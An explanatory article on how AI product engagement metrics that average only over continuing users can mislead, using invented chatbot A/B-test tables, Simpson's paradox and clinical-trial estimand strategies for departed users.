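# Selection bias in AI product metrics that count only continuing users

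## What engagement metrics count and whom they leave out

An engagement metric is a number that summarises how people use a product, such as how many messages they send, how long they stay or how often they come back. Makers of AI assistants publish these metrics, show them to investors and use them to choose between versions of a product. Most are averages, calculated by dividing a total by the number of people, conversations or subscriptions included (the denominator). Selection bias is the error that arises when being included is related to what the average measures.

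One source of the bias is that engagement metrics can leave out people who stop using the product. For example, a company changes its chatbot, and some users like the change while others leave. A month later, the company calculates minutes per active user, and the people who left count toward neither the total minutes nor the number of users. This average is a *conditional metric* because it covers only people who meet a condition after the product has changed, such as still being active. If the change affected who meets the condition, the metric can move because people behave differently or because it covers a different group of people, and the company cannot tell which from the metric alone.

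Some engagement metrics do count users who quit. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Unlike messages per active user, a return rate includes people who quit if its denominator is everyone who started.

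### Five denominators

The most inclusive denominator in an experiment is the number of *assigned users*, meaning everyone the company placed in one arm of the experiment, whether or not they keep using the product. Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to 10,000 users. By the fourth week, 2,000 have stopped using it, and the other 8,000 send 120,000 messages that week. That is 15 messages per active user, but 12 per assigned user. The figure of 12 is a *whole-group average* because it still counts the users who left.

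Published figures on AI use often don't make clear whether they cover everyone who started or only those who stayed. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The company took a 0.1% sample of accounts opened from October 2025 onwards and compared each user's messages over the latest 28 days with the same user's first 28 days. It left out banned users, minors and people who sent nothing in the 28 days after opening the account. Its description of the data doesn't make clear whether someone who sent a hundred messages in the first month and none in the sixth is counted as a zero or dropped. The 50% rise describes everyone who got started if such users count as zeros, but only those who stayed if they are dropped. If half the users had left and OpenAI had dropped them, and if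 stayers and leavers had begun at the same level, a 50% rise per remaining user would be a 25% fall per original user. The distinction matters commercially because OpenAI cites the same figure in *The work now within reach* when it explains how its revenue grows with use.

Other metrics use conversations or messages as the denominator. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the share of ChatGPT messages on each topic, and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports how one such share changed. In these figures, a person who sends fifty messages counts fifty times as much as a person who sends one, and a person who has left isn't counted. The fall in writing could mean that the same people now ask for other things, or that newcomers with other needs have arrived. The user base has certainly changed. OpenAI found the fastest growth since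 July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. The *Signals* data also rank countries by messages per person, counting people who have never opened ChatGPT in the denominator.

Survey percentages are calculated only from the people who answered. In *What Link data tells us about AI spending*, the payments company Stripe reports that 80% of the 394 customers it surveyed from Link, its digital wallet, had used a chat-based agent in the past month. That 80% represents about 315 people, all of them Link customers who were willing to fill in a questionnaire.

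Finally, the denominator of a subscriber metric includes only people who are paying at the time. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a working paper based on card payments, found that nearly all US consumers who pay for a major AI service are on basic plans costing $30 a month or less. A figure like this for April would leave out anyone who cancelled in March, whatever plan they had.

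A product change can alter a ratio's denominator as well as its numerator, which makes the ratio hard to interpret even if nobody has left. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a catalogue of mistakes from thousands of experiments at Microsoft, describes a test that moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page. The block's click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times it was displayed) fell by 40% because displays rose by 200% while clicks rose by only 74%. Dmitriev and colleagues advise experimenters always to report the numerator and denominator beside the ratio.

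### What an A/B test guarantees

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on a live product. The company randomly assigns users to the existing version (A, the control) or a version with one change (B, the treatment), then compares what the two groups do. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) formalises a common design in which each user has a fixed probability of entering the experiment and, once in it, another fixed probability of getting the new version, independently of everyone else. AI companies appear to run such tests all the time. Every day, the search agency Resoneo reads the settings embedded in ChatGPT's public web page. Its *ChatGPT experiments* counts about 577 feature gates, which are switches that control who sees which feature, though a switch isn't necessarily part of an experiment.

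Three letters are enough to describe a test in which people may leave.

- Z is the version a user gets: Z = 1 for the new one, Z = 0 for the old.
- S records whether the person is still a user when the company measures: S = 1 if so, S = 0 if not.
- Y is the outcome of interest, for instance the number of messages in the fourth week.

Each person has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what would happen to that person under the new version, and Y(0) is what would happen under the old one. Whether the person stays also has two potential values, S(1) and S(0). The company sees only one of each pair, because each person gets only one version at a time. It therefore can't observe the effect on any one person, Y(1) − Y(0). Experimenters instead try to estimate the average effect over everyone they assigned, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average.

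Randomisation lets the company estimate this average. A coin toss determines Z regardless of the user's traits, so at assignment the two arms contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. They have similar shares of heavy users and of people about to lose patience, and they are also balanced on traits nobody has recorded, including the potential outcomes. The average of Y in the new arm therefore estimates E[Y(1)], the average in the old arm estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference estimates the effect. If Y is a count of messages, this works even when people leave, because someone who has left sends none and the company can record a zero.

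If the company averages only over people who are still there, in the new arm it estimates E[Y(1) | S(1) = 1], where the bar means "among those for whom". This is the average among people who stay when given the new version. In the old arm it estimates E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1], the average among people who stay when given the old one. The coin toss balanced the people who entered, but it did not control who stayed. Many people would belong to both groups, but the groups are not the same, so the difference between the two averages mixes the effect of the change with the difference between the groups.

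Selection bias can remain even when both arms retain the same number of users. Suppose, to continue the invented case, that each arm starts with 10,000 users and ends with 8,000. The new version gives long, thorough answers and loses people who wanted a quick fact. The old version gives short answers and loses people with long programming tasks. Retention is 80% in both arms, so a dashboard would show no problem, even though the two arms now contain different kinds of users.

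*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a less obvious version of the problem at LinkedIn. Engineers were testing recommendation models on "passive" job seekers, and over time the better model had proportionally fewer users in its analysis, because the treatment could change whether a user was passive and therefore counted. They saw the same pattern in experiments meant to bring back dormant members, where a success removes a person from the dormant group. Part of their remedy was to count users from the start of the experiment.

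The damage from such a condition varies from case to case. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019), researchers recommended 20 accounts to each user and analysed only the users who followed all of them, about 1.8% of those eligible. They acknowledged that this could bias the comparison, since users followed the accounts after being randomly assigned to groups. They judged the bias small because about the same share of users followed the accounts in every group, and those users looked nearly identical across groups in country, language and type of device. This is reasonable evidence, but as the invented chatbot case shows, groups that match in these ways can still differ in traits that nobody recorded.

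### Three ways of dropping out

The clearest way for a person to drop out of a metric is to leave the product altogether (S = 0). The company can see that the person has stopped sending messages, but not what they do instead.

A user can also stay with a product but never use the feature under study. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises an interview with the newsletter Big Technology in which Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and 250 million use voice, including dictation. An average over voice users leaves out about four in five of that week's ChatGPT users. If a redesign of the voice mode leads its more impatient users to stop using it, they drop out of the voice figures but still count as ChatGPT users elsewhere. The app experiments in *How to Measure Your App* (2020) show that such gaps are common. In one, only about 54%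 of users had any value for the performance metric being studied; in others, about 85% or 89% did. The researchers had picked experiments in which the change should not have affected the metric, yet in some of them the share of users with a value differed between the arms by more than chance would explain.

The third way users go uncounted is by using the feature without giving feedback. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019), a paper by researchers at Google, distinguishes this from ordinary inactivity. A company can observe every user's engagement in an A/B test, and no engagement is itself an observation, but an ignored survey doesn't show what that person thought. The paper also points out that the version a user receives and the user's own traits can both affect how likely they are to answer. A chatbot that mildly annoys people might push them to complain or might make them close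 the survey window. Average satisfaction among respondents would differ between the two cases, even though the annoyance was the same.

The same notation works if S = 1 means "used voice" or "answered the survey", and the comparison goes wrong in the same way. However, the company still has a full record of how a user who skips voice or the survey behaves, whereas its record of someone who has left ends when they leave.

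### How many subscribers leave

Metrics that count only continuing users are more misleading when many users leave, and a study by Egan and colleagues, published in October 2026, indicates that a great many do. The study used anonymised credit and debit card records covering 174 million US consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026 to follow the same consumers over time and across four providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four. Annual retention, the share of a group of paying customers who still subscribe a year later, ranged from 20% to 45% depending on the provider, so every provider lost more than half its paying customers within a year.

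If customers leave at a steady pace, those rates imply that between 6% and 13% of the remaining subscribers leave each month, and a three-month test would lose between 18% and 33% of the subscribers it began with. These departures bias a comparison only when the two versions lose different people. Egan and colleagues also found that switching between providers rises around major model releases, so customers do respond to differences between products. A rival's release reaches both arms of a test, but the customers who remain in each arm will differ if one version is better at keeping a certain kind of customer.

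Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, compared the figures with a median retention of 91% among firms selling software to businesses, but that number tracks revenue from companies, and Lisa grants that the two are not directly comparable. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, notes that the main analysis kept only months in which a consumer made at least 20 card transactions, which reduced the sample to 82 million people, and that customers may come back later or pay by another route. The records also exclude free accounts. Someone who cancels a subscription but keeps using the free version drops out of the per-subscriber metric, so card data probably overstate how many people stop using a chatbot entirely.

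Other sources report different retention rates. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, an undated page from a firm that sells card data, reports that 74% of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after three quarters. If customers kept leaving at the same rate, about 67% would remain after a year, far above 45%. The extra quarter therefore cannot explain the gap, but a different period, panel or definition of a continuing customer might. PNC Bank's data also suggest that subscriptions are "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, from the venture capital firm a16z, covers both paying and non-paying users and cites estimates that 50% of ChatGPT's desktop users and 25% of those of Google's Gemini are still using the product in the twelfth month. The exact rate is unsettled,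 but even by the most favourable of these figures, about a quarter of ChatGPT's paying customers leave within nine months, enough that those who remain could well differ from those who started.

Payment records also don't show why a customer left, or whether leaving was a loss. *Welfare* means how well off people are compared with how well off they would have been without the product or the change. Economists sometimes estimate it by asking how much money people would accept to give a product up, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) did for generative AI. That amount need not rise with the number of messages sent. A subscriber who moved to a better rival may have gained by leaving, while another may stay with a chatbot that has got worse, because moving years of saved conversations is too much work.

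## How the average per remaining user can rise when no user gains

Suppose a company tests a change that makes its chatbot slightly worse. Users fall into four groups, depending on whether they would keep using the chatbot under each version. An *always-stayer* would stay under both versions, and a *never-stayer* would leave under both. A *driven-away user* would stay only under the old version, and a *won-over user* would stay only under the new one. The table gives invented figures for 100 assigned users, none of whom are won-over users.

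| Group | People | Minutes a day, old version | Minutes a day, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy always-stayers | 20 | 60 | 57 |
| Casual always-stayers | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Driven-away casual users | 30 | 10 | gone |
| Never-stayers | 20 | gone | gone |
| Remaining users | | 80 | 50 |
| Total minutes | | 1,800 | 1,410 |
| Minutes per remaining user | | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| Minutes per assigned user | | 18.0 | 14.1 |

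In a large A/B test, one arm would match the old-version column and the other the new-version column, so minutes per remaining user would be 25% higher in the new arm. But nobody in the table spends more time with the chatbot under the new version. Every always-stayer spends less, 30 people leave, and the whole-group average falls from 18.0 to 14.1 minutes.

The whole-group average equals the average per remaining user multiplied by the share of users who remain: 22.5 × 0.8 = 18.0, and 28.2 × 0.5 = 14.1. With retention down from 80% to 50%, minutes per remaining user would have had to rise from 22.5 to 36 to keep total use level. Readers can therefore work out the whole-group average if a company publishes retention alongside its average per remaining user. But they can't tell from those numbers whether the people who stayed use the chatbot more or less than they would have done.

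### Splitting the change into two parts

Under the old version, the 80 remaining users are the 50 always-stayers and the 30 driven-away users. The always-stayers average 30 minutes and the driven-away users 10, which brings the combined average down to 22.5. Under the new version only the always-stayers remain, and they average 28.2. A fair comparison for them would be 28.2 against 30, but the company compares 28.2 with 22.5. Adding and subtracting 30 separates the two things that happened:

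28.2 − 22.5 = (28.2 − 30) + (30 − 22.5)

+5.7 = −1.8 + 7.5

The −1.8 is the effect on always-stayers. The +7.5 is the *composition effect*, the part of the metric's change that comes from averaging over a different set of people.

The size of the composition effect depends on how many people leave and how much their usage differs from that of the people who remain. Driven-away users make up 30 of the old version's 80 stayers, a share of 0.375, and they use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day less than always-stayers do, so the effect is 0.375 × (30 − 10) = 7.5 minutes a day. If the people who left had used the chatbot for the same average time as everyone else, the effect would have been zero however many left.

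A change can also win people over, so the general formula needs a term for them. Write A₀ and A₁ for the always-stayers' average under the old and new versions, D₀ for the driven-away users' average under the old version, and W₁ for the won-over users' average under the new one. Let d be the driven-away share of the old version's stayers, and w the won-over share of the new version's stayers. The old average is then A₀ − d(A₀ − D₀), the new average is A₁ − w(A₁ − W₁), and the difference between them is

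**change in the metric = (A₁ − A₀) + d(A₀ − D₀) − w(A₁ − W₁)**

Everything after the first bracket is the composition effect. If it is larger than the effect on always-stayers and has the opposite sign, the metric moves in the opposite direction to the effect on always-stayers. In the example, w is zero and the always-stayers lose 1.8 minutes, so the metric rises if d × 20 exceeds 1.8, which means d must be above 9%. Five driven-away users beside the 50 always-stayers would be enough.

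Selection bias can occur even when retention is equal, as in the earlier case of long and short answers, because d and w can be equal while the users lost and the users gained differ in how much they use the chatbot.

The assumed size of the won-over term can change the sign of the estimated effect on always-stayers. *Logs with zeros?* (2022), an econometrics paper, re-examines a treatment that raised average working hours by 11% and the share of people working at all by 5.5 percentage points, to estimate whether people who would have worked anyway also worked longer. If the people drawn into work put in as many hours as the others, the data imply that those who would have worked anyway lost about one hour a week. If the newcomers worked 25% fewer hours than the others, the effect on the others was close to zero, and if they worked half as many, it was a gain of about an hour. The three estimates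 use the same data and differ only in the assumed gap between the groups. A company estimating the effect on its own always-stayers faces the same difficulty.

The example assumes that light users are the ones who leave, and Reddit provides good evidence of this. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions posted there between 2007 and 2014. Monthly posts per active user rose with the time since a user's first post. When the paper grouped each year's newcomers by how long they stayed, those who left early had posted less from the beginning, while those who stayed posted at a steady or slightly declining rate. The average rose because the less active users had left. The study did not involve a new version, but the arithmetic is the same if a user's first month stands for the old version and a later month for the new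 one.

An average can also change when events, rather than people, drop out of it. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the MSN home page in which links opened in a new browser tab. The page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, a surprising increase for a one-line change. In the control arm, people returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's stored copy. In the treatment arm, the home page was still open in its old tab, so many of those quick reloads didn't happen. The average rose because there were 7.8% fewer page loads and the missing ones were mostly fast.

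### Value instead of minutes

Fewer minutes needn't be a loss, since a person who gets an answer sooner may be better off. But even a direct measure of benefit can still mislead if the company averages it over only the remaining users. Suppose the company could observe exactly how much each person gains from the chatbot, in dollars a month, compared with their next-best alternative, such as a rival product or a search engine. Anyone who leaves turns to that alternative, so their gain is zero by definition.

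| Group | People | Value, old version | Value, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy always-stayers | 20 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Casual always-stayers | 30 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Driven-away casual users | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Never-stayers | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Value per remaining user | | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Value per assigned user | | 3.60 | 2.75 |

Nobody gains from the change and 80 of the 100 people lose, yet value per remaining user rises by $1. The formula gives the same result. Always-stayers lose 0.5 on average, and the composition effect adds 0.375 × (6 − 2) = 1.5. Across all 100 people, the change reduces value by $85 a month, including $60 lost by the driven-away users, whom the metric omits. Even if the company measures each user's benefit perfectly, the average is misleading because it includes only the users who remain.

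### When an improvement lowers the metric

The reverse change lowers the average even though no user is worse off. The company currently has the worse version and tests the better one. Heavy users go from 57 minutes to 60, casual users go from 9 to 10, and 30 casual users who would have left now stay. All 80 of these users are better off, but minutes per remaining user fall from 28.2 to 22.5, and value per remaining user falls from 5.5 to 4.5. In the formula, the always-stayers' gain raises average minutes by 1.8, while the won-over users lower it by 7.5 because they average 20 minutes less than the always-stayers. A team that launched only changes that raised its average would reject the better version.

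GoPractice's *How engagement metrics can be misleading*, an article from a training company for product managers, describes how this could happen. One team adds a feature that leads more new users to stay through their first weeks. A second team runs an older feature that people rarely use in their first month. The number of people using the older feature barely changes, but there are now more active users, so the percentage who use it drops, and the second team starts looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

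That case is hypothetical, but its author also describes a real one from Workplace by Facebook, a communication tool for companies. The team wanted to raise time spent per weekly active user. When a large company with low engagement signed up, the average fell, even though gaining a large customer is good for the product. After months of investigating such changes, the team changed how it measured engagement. GoPractice recommends A/B tests as the best remedy. These tests account for customers who happen to arrive during the test, because such customers are spread similarly across both arms, but not for users who leave or join because of the new version.

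### The link to Simpson's paradox

In the first table, among users who remain, heavy users go from 60 minutes to 57 and casual users from 10 to 9. Usage falls in both groups, but the combined average rises. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

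The combined average weights each group by its share of the remaining users, and those shares can differ between the two versions. Heavy users are 25% of those who remain under the old version and 40% under the new one. The combined average is therefore 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5 under the old version and 0.40 × 57 + 0.60 × 9 = 28.2 under the new one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a reversal can occur only if the grouping trait is correlated with the treatment. Random assignment removes that correlation, apart from chance, so experimenters often regard a randomised test as safe from the paradox. In the example, the test is safe at the start, when heavy users are 20% of both arms, but the correlation returns when the company excludes the people who left. The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables.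 That low rate isn't very reassuring here, because the users who leave a product aren't a random sample. They tend to be a particular kind of user, as they were on Reddit.

*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) collects cases in which drop-out reversed a trend in real data. On Facebook, the average time people spent on each feed item seemed to increase during a session, but among sessions of equal length it decreased, which suggests that people were starting to skim. The overall average rose because fast readers tended to have short sessions, leaving mainly slow readers in the later minutes. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, askers seemed more likely to accept answers written later in a session, but among sessions with the same number of answers, they were less likely to. These comparisons are limited because a session's length is known only once it has ended.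 If people stop because they are tiring, grouping sessions by length also selects on behaviour.

Newcomers can also produce a reversal, by lowering the overall average while the averages within cohorts rise. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average Reddit comment shortened from 204 to 176 on their measure between 2008 and 2014. Over the same years, the average rose from 198 to 229 for users who joined in 2008. For those who joined in 2010, it rose from 184 in their first year to 204 in 2014. Later arrivals wrote shorter comments and were far more numerous, so they pulled the overall average down.

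Looking at groups separately would have exposed the problem in the chatbot example, but only because the casual users who left had used the old version about as much as those who stayed. Suppose instead that the 30 casual always-stayers had used the old version for 13 minutes a day and the 30 driven-away casual users for 7. The casual average would still have been 10 minutes. If the always-stayers then dropped to 12 minutes, the average per remaining casual user would have risen from 10 to 12, even though no casual user spent more time with the chatbot.

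Users must also be grouped by what they did before the test. *Inform Product Change through Experimentation with Data-Driven Behavioral Segmentation* (2022), which reports on experiments at Yahoo, warns that grouping users by what they do during the experiment invalidates the comparison within each group.

### Medians and averages per conversation

Analysts often replace an average with a median, the middle value when users are ranked, because a few extreme users can't distort it. But the median still describes only the users who remain. In the chatbot example, it moves in the right direction, from 10 minutes to 9, because casual users are still the majority. If the change had driven away 45 casual users instead of 30, 20 heavy users and 15 casual ones would have remained, and the median would have risen from 10 to 57. Over all 100 assigned users, with leavers counted as zeros, it would have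 fallen from 10 to 0.

Xiang, Bosch and Lok (2021), in *The survival-incorporated median versus the median in the survivors*, constructed a medical example in which the better treatment looks worse when only survivors are counted. Under the first treatment, 44% of patients die, 26% survive with a bad score on a test of mental function, and 30% survive with a good one. Under the second, 20% die, 45% survive with a bad score, and 35% survive with a good one. More patients survive under the second treatment, and more end up with a good score, but the median survivor has a good score under the first treatment and a bad score under the second. Xiang and colleagues propose taking the median over all patients, with death ranked below every score. That median is a bad score under both treatments, so the apparent trade-off between survival and mental function disappears, but the median alone still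 doesn't show that the second treatment is better.

Averaging per conversation adds to the problem because it gives heavy users more weight. Suppose heavy users hold six conversations a day and casual users hold one. Under the old version, heavy users are a quarter of the remaining people but have two thirds of the conversations. If the new version drives away half of those casual users, heavy users' share of conversations rises to four fifths. Suppose also that the old chatbot succeeds in 80% of heavy users' conversations and 50% of casual users', for an overall rate of 70%. If the new version lowers both groups' rates by one percentage point, the overall rate still rises to 73%.

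Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, compared averaging over all events with calculating each user's rate and averaging those rates. In their small numerical example, a treatment lowers the click rate per event from 0.64 to 0.54 but raises the click rate per user from 0.50 to 0.67. They report that the two methods have also given effects of opposite sign in experiments at eBay.

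Dmitriev and colleagues generally prefer averaging across users, partly because the experiment fixes how many users are in each arm. That reasoning holds for assigned users but not for active users, whose number the treatment can change. In the invented case, the average success rate per remaining user rises as well, from 57.5% to 61%.

### Conditional-on-positive comparisons

Economists face the same problem with data on spending and working hours, where many people have a value of zero. Angrist and Pischke discuss the *conditional-on-positive* comparison, which includes only people whose outcome is above zero, in *Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter from the 2008 draft of their econometrics textbook. Minutes per remaining user is a comparison of this kind if a remaining user is anyone with more than zero minutes. Angrist and Pischke show that even in a randomised trial, this comparison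 equals a causal effect plus selection bias. In the chatbot example, the causal effect is −1.8 and the selection bias is +7.5.

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned nearly 6,000 Americans to different insurance plans. People with free care cost an average of $749 a year, and people who had to pay a deductible (the first part of their bills) cost $608, or 19% less. The deductible also reduced the share of people who used any care from 86.8% to 72.3%. Dividing average cost by that share gives about $863 per person who used care under the free plan and $841 under the deductible, which is less than 3% lower. An analyst who looked only at people who used care would conclude that the deductible hardly mattered. The gap is probably smaller among these people because the deductible led people with small medical needs to stop going to the doctor, which left costlier patients in the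 average.

Some researchers report such a result in two parts, how many people participate and how much participants spend. In the chatbot example, the fall in retention accounts for −8.46 minutes per assigned user and the higher average among those who remain accounts for +4.56, which add up to the observed −3.90. But the +4.56 doesn't come from anyone using the chatbot more, so the company can't interpret it as the effect of the new version on people who stayed.

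Angrist and Pischke allow one exception, when the treatment does not affect whether a person's outcome is positive. This must hold for each person, or at least the people who leave the group with positive outcomes must be like those who join it.

Their split also differs from the formula above when a change wins over users who would have left under the old version. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) uses the same form, but calls the causal effect the *intensive margin* and the selection term the *extensive margin*. Both works average the causal effect over everyone who would take part under the new treatment, including won-over users. This requires a value for won-over users' outcomes under the old version. That value is zero for minutes or medical bills, but a satisfaction score has no natural value for someone who would have left.

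## Whether a departed user's outcome is zero, undefined or unrecorded

Medical statisticians encountered undefined outcomes in trials that measure patients' health long after treatment. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a trial from the early 1990s of a drug for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The outcome was quality of life after two years, measured by lung capacity, and many patients died before then. People on the project were trying to treat their measurements as missing data, which usually means estimating each absent value from similar patients. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, reject that approach because there is no value to estimate. A dead patient's lung capacity is undefined, rather than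 low or unrecorded, a situation known as *truncation by death*. Zhang and Rubin therefore let an outcome be either a number or a symbol for "undefined", which Rubin writes as an asterisk.

A patient who is alive but misses the two-year appointment still has a quality of life, but the researchers have no record of it. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) calls this *censoring* to distinguish it from truncation. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024) points out that both can occur in one trial, so researchers may have to treat some absent values as censored and others as truncated.

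Employment is a third case. Rubin notes that truncation is a problem for measuring a job-training programme's effect on wages, but not its effect on income. Someone without a job earns zero, but their wage is undefined because it is earnings divided by hours worked, and both are zero.

### The three kinds in an AI product

A person who leaves a chatbot has outcomes of all three kinds at once.

| Outcome in the month after leaving | Kind | Reason |
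|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use, messages sent | Zero | The person did none of this, and the company knows it |
| Share of conversations that succeed, accuracy of answers per conversation | Undefined | There were no conversations to judge |
| Wellbeing, productivity at work, knowledge of a subject | Unrecorded | The person still has these, but the company no longer observes them |

A user's satisfaction can be either unrecorded or undefined. Someone who used the chatbot in April but ignored the survey has an opinion of that month's answers, but the company didn't record it. Someone who left in March received no answers in April, so their satisfaction with those answers is undefined, although they may well have an opinion of the company.

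Each kind of outcome needs different treatment, and confusing them can produce large errors. Suppose the company in the earlier chatbot example treats leavers' minutes as missing and fills them in with the average for casual users who stayed. That adds 20 people at 10 minutes under the old version and 50 people at 9 minutes under the new one. The whole-group averages become 20.0 and 18.6 minutes, a fall of 1.4. The true fall was 3.9, because the people who left spent no minutes with the chatbot.

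Scoring an undefined outcome as zero causes the opposite problem. A second hypothetical chatbot has a new version that is slower but more accurate. Under the old version, 80 of 100 users stay and 70% of each remaining user's conversations succeed. Under the new version, 50 stay and 75% succeed. The new version gives better answers to fewer people, but if the company gives everyone who left a success rate of zero, the average falls from 56% to 37.5% and the answers seem to have got much worse.

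Scoring an unrecorded outcome as zero can be just as misleading as leaving the user out. A student who stops using an AI tutor after passing the exam has learned a good deal, but would enter the average as someone who learned nothing.

The remaining mistake is to drop people whose outcome is undefined and compare the rest. *Principal Stratum Strategy* (Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which this caused years of concern. A trial randomly assigned 18,882 men to the drug finasteride or a placebo to see whether the drug prevented prostate cancer. Fewer men on finasteride developed cancer, but those who did were more likely to have an aggressive form. A man without cancer has no tumour to grade, so the comparison of aggressiveness covered only men who developed cancer, and the drug had affected which men did. A later analysis that accounted for this and for the drug's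 effect on how biopsies were graded cast doubt on the apparent harm. Long-term follow-up didn't support the concern either.

### Five ways to handle a departure

Drug regulators now expect researchers to settle such matters before a trial begins. Their guideline is E9(R1), the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which draws up common standards for medicines. An *estimand* is a precise statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. Part of it covers *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether it exists. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) divides the common ones into treatment-modifying events, such as stopping a drug early, and truncating events, such as death.

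ICH lists five strategies for dealing with these events, and the choice of strategy can affect the result more than anything in the data. Kahan and colleagues describe an imaginary participant who stops treatment before the final measurement in month two. One strategy gives this person a score of 0, another uses the month-one score of 3, and a third uses 9, the score they would have had if they had continued. ICH wrote the strategies for medicine, but each corresponds to a question an AI company could ask about a new version.

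Under a *treatment policy* strategy, researchers use everyone's outcome whether or not the event occurred. For a chatbot, this means asking how all the people who received the new version are doing after three months, including those who have left. Minutes per assigned user fits this strategy, and so would a measure of everyone's productivity. Outcomes count whatever their cause, so if a worse chatbot drives people to an excellent rival, their good results there count in the worse chatbot's favour. The strategy can't handle undefined outcomes, because it needs a value from after the event. If outcomes are unrecorded, the company has to keep collecting data, and ICH warns that it will often be implausible to assume that people who stopped are doing about as well as those who continued.

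A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A company might measure the share of assigned users who are still there and getting correct answers, which counts leaving as a failure, like a wrong answer. Or it might give each leaver a score. Kahan and colleagues note that each choice of score defines a different estimand, and in the example of the slower, more accurate chatbot, the result depends on that choice. If leavers score zero, the new version averages 37.5 against the old version's 56. If they score 50, it still loses, 62.5 to 66, but it wins with any score above about 62. The score represents how bad the company thinks it is for a user to leave. ICH asks that such scores reflect the person's actual lack of benefit, and adds that death may deserve a different score from stopping a drug because of side effects.

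With a *hypothetical* strategy, the company would ask how good the answers would be if nobody left. Kahan and colleagues say researchers must specify how the event, here a user leaving, would have been prevented, because the outcome depends on it. A user who stays because the company cut the price may have different conversations from one who stays because it removed an irritating feature. Analysts can also adopt this strategy by accident. If they mark leavers' data as missing and run a standard statistical model, the model fills in the scores those users would have had if they had stayed. This strategy implicitly treats leaving as a nuisance that obscures the product's real quality. ICH is wary of it when the treatment itself made people stop, because being unable to tolerate a treatment may be evidence that it has failed.

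A *while-on-treatment* strategy uses outcomes only up to the event, so the company would ask how satisfied people were while they used the chatbot. It ignores how long they used it. Kahan and colleagues point out that this strategy can make a treatment look effective when all it does is make people stop sooner. Suppose users rate any chatbot 8 out of 10 in their first month and one point lower each month after that. If everyone stays for four months, the average final rating is 5. If half leave after the first month, it is 6.5. ICH therefore recommends reporting both the result and when people stopped.

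Finally, a *principal stratum* strategy restricts the question to people whom the event would affect in a particular way, such as those who would keep using the chatbot under either version. Answer quality is defined under both versions for these always-stayers, so the comparison makes sense even if departed users' outcomes are undefined. But the strategy gives no weight to users who are driven away. Kahan and colleagues describe a drug that causes severe side effects in most patients and helps the few who can tolerate it. The estimate for those few would be favourable, but doctors who acted on it would harm most of the people they treated, because nobody can tell in advance who will tolerate the drug. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) also notes that the people who would survive under either treatment can change as follow-up goes on, so a three-month effect and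 a twelve-month effect may describe different people.

### Whether to put a number on leaving

Rubin objects to composite scores that give death a number. To score a dead patient's quality of life as zero, a researcher has to know how death compares with every possible state of health, and Rubin doubts that anyone does. The comparison also differs between people, since a frail 90-year-old might prefer a poor quality of life to death while an Olympic athlete might not. Rubin uses an invented trial to show that such scoring can completely hide a treatment's benefit. He would rather report the facts with the asterisk in place and leave the value judgements to others.

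One reply is that somebody has to make those judgements. A doctor choosing between a drug that saves more lives and one that leaves survivors healthier must weigh the two benefits, and a company deciding whether to launch a version that improves answers but loses users faces a similar choice. ICH partly agrees, since it considers an average among survivors inappropriate as the only measure of a treatment that saves lives. The statistician Edward Korn proposed giving patients who died the lowest possible score. Rubin's *Rejoinder* (2006) answers that this mixes up the scientific effect of a treatment with personal views about death.

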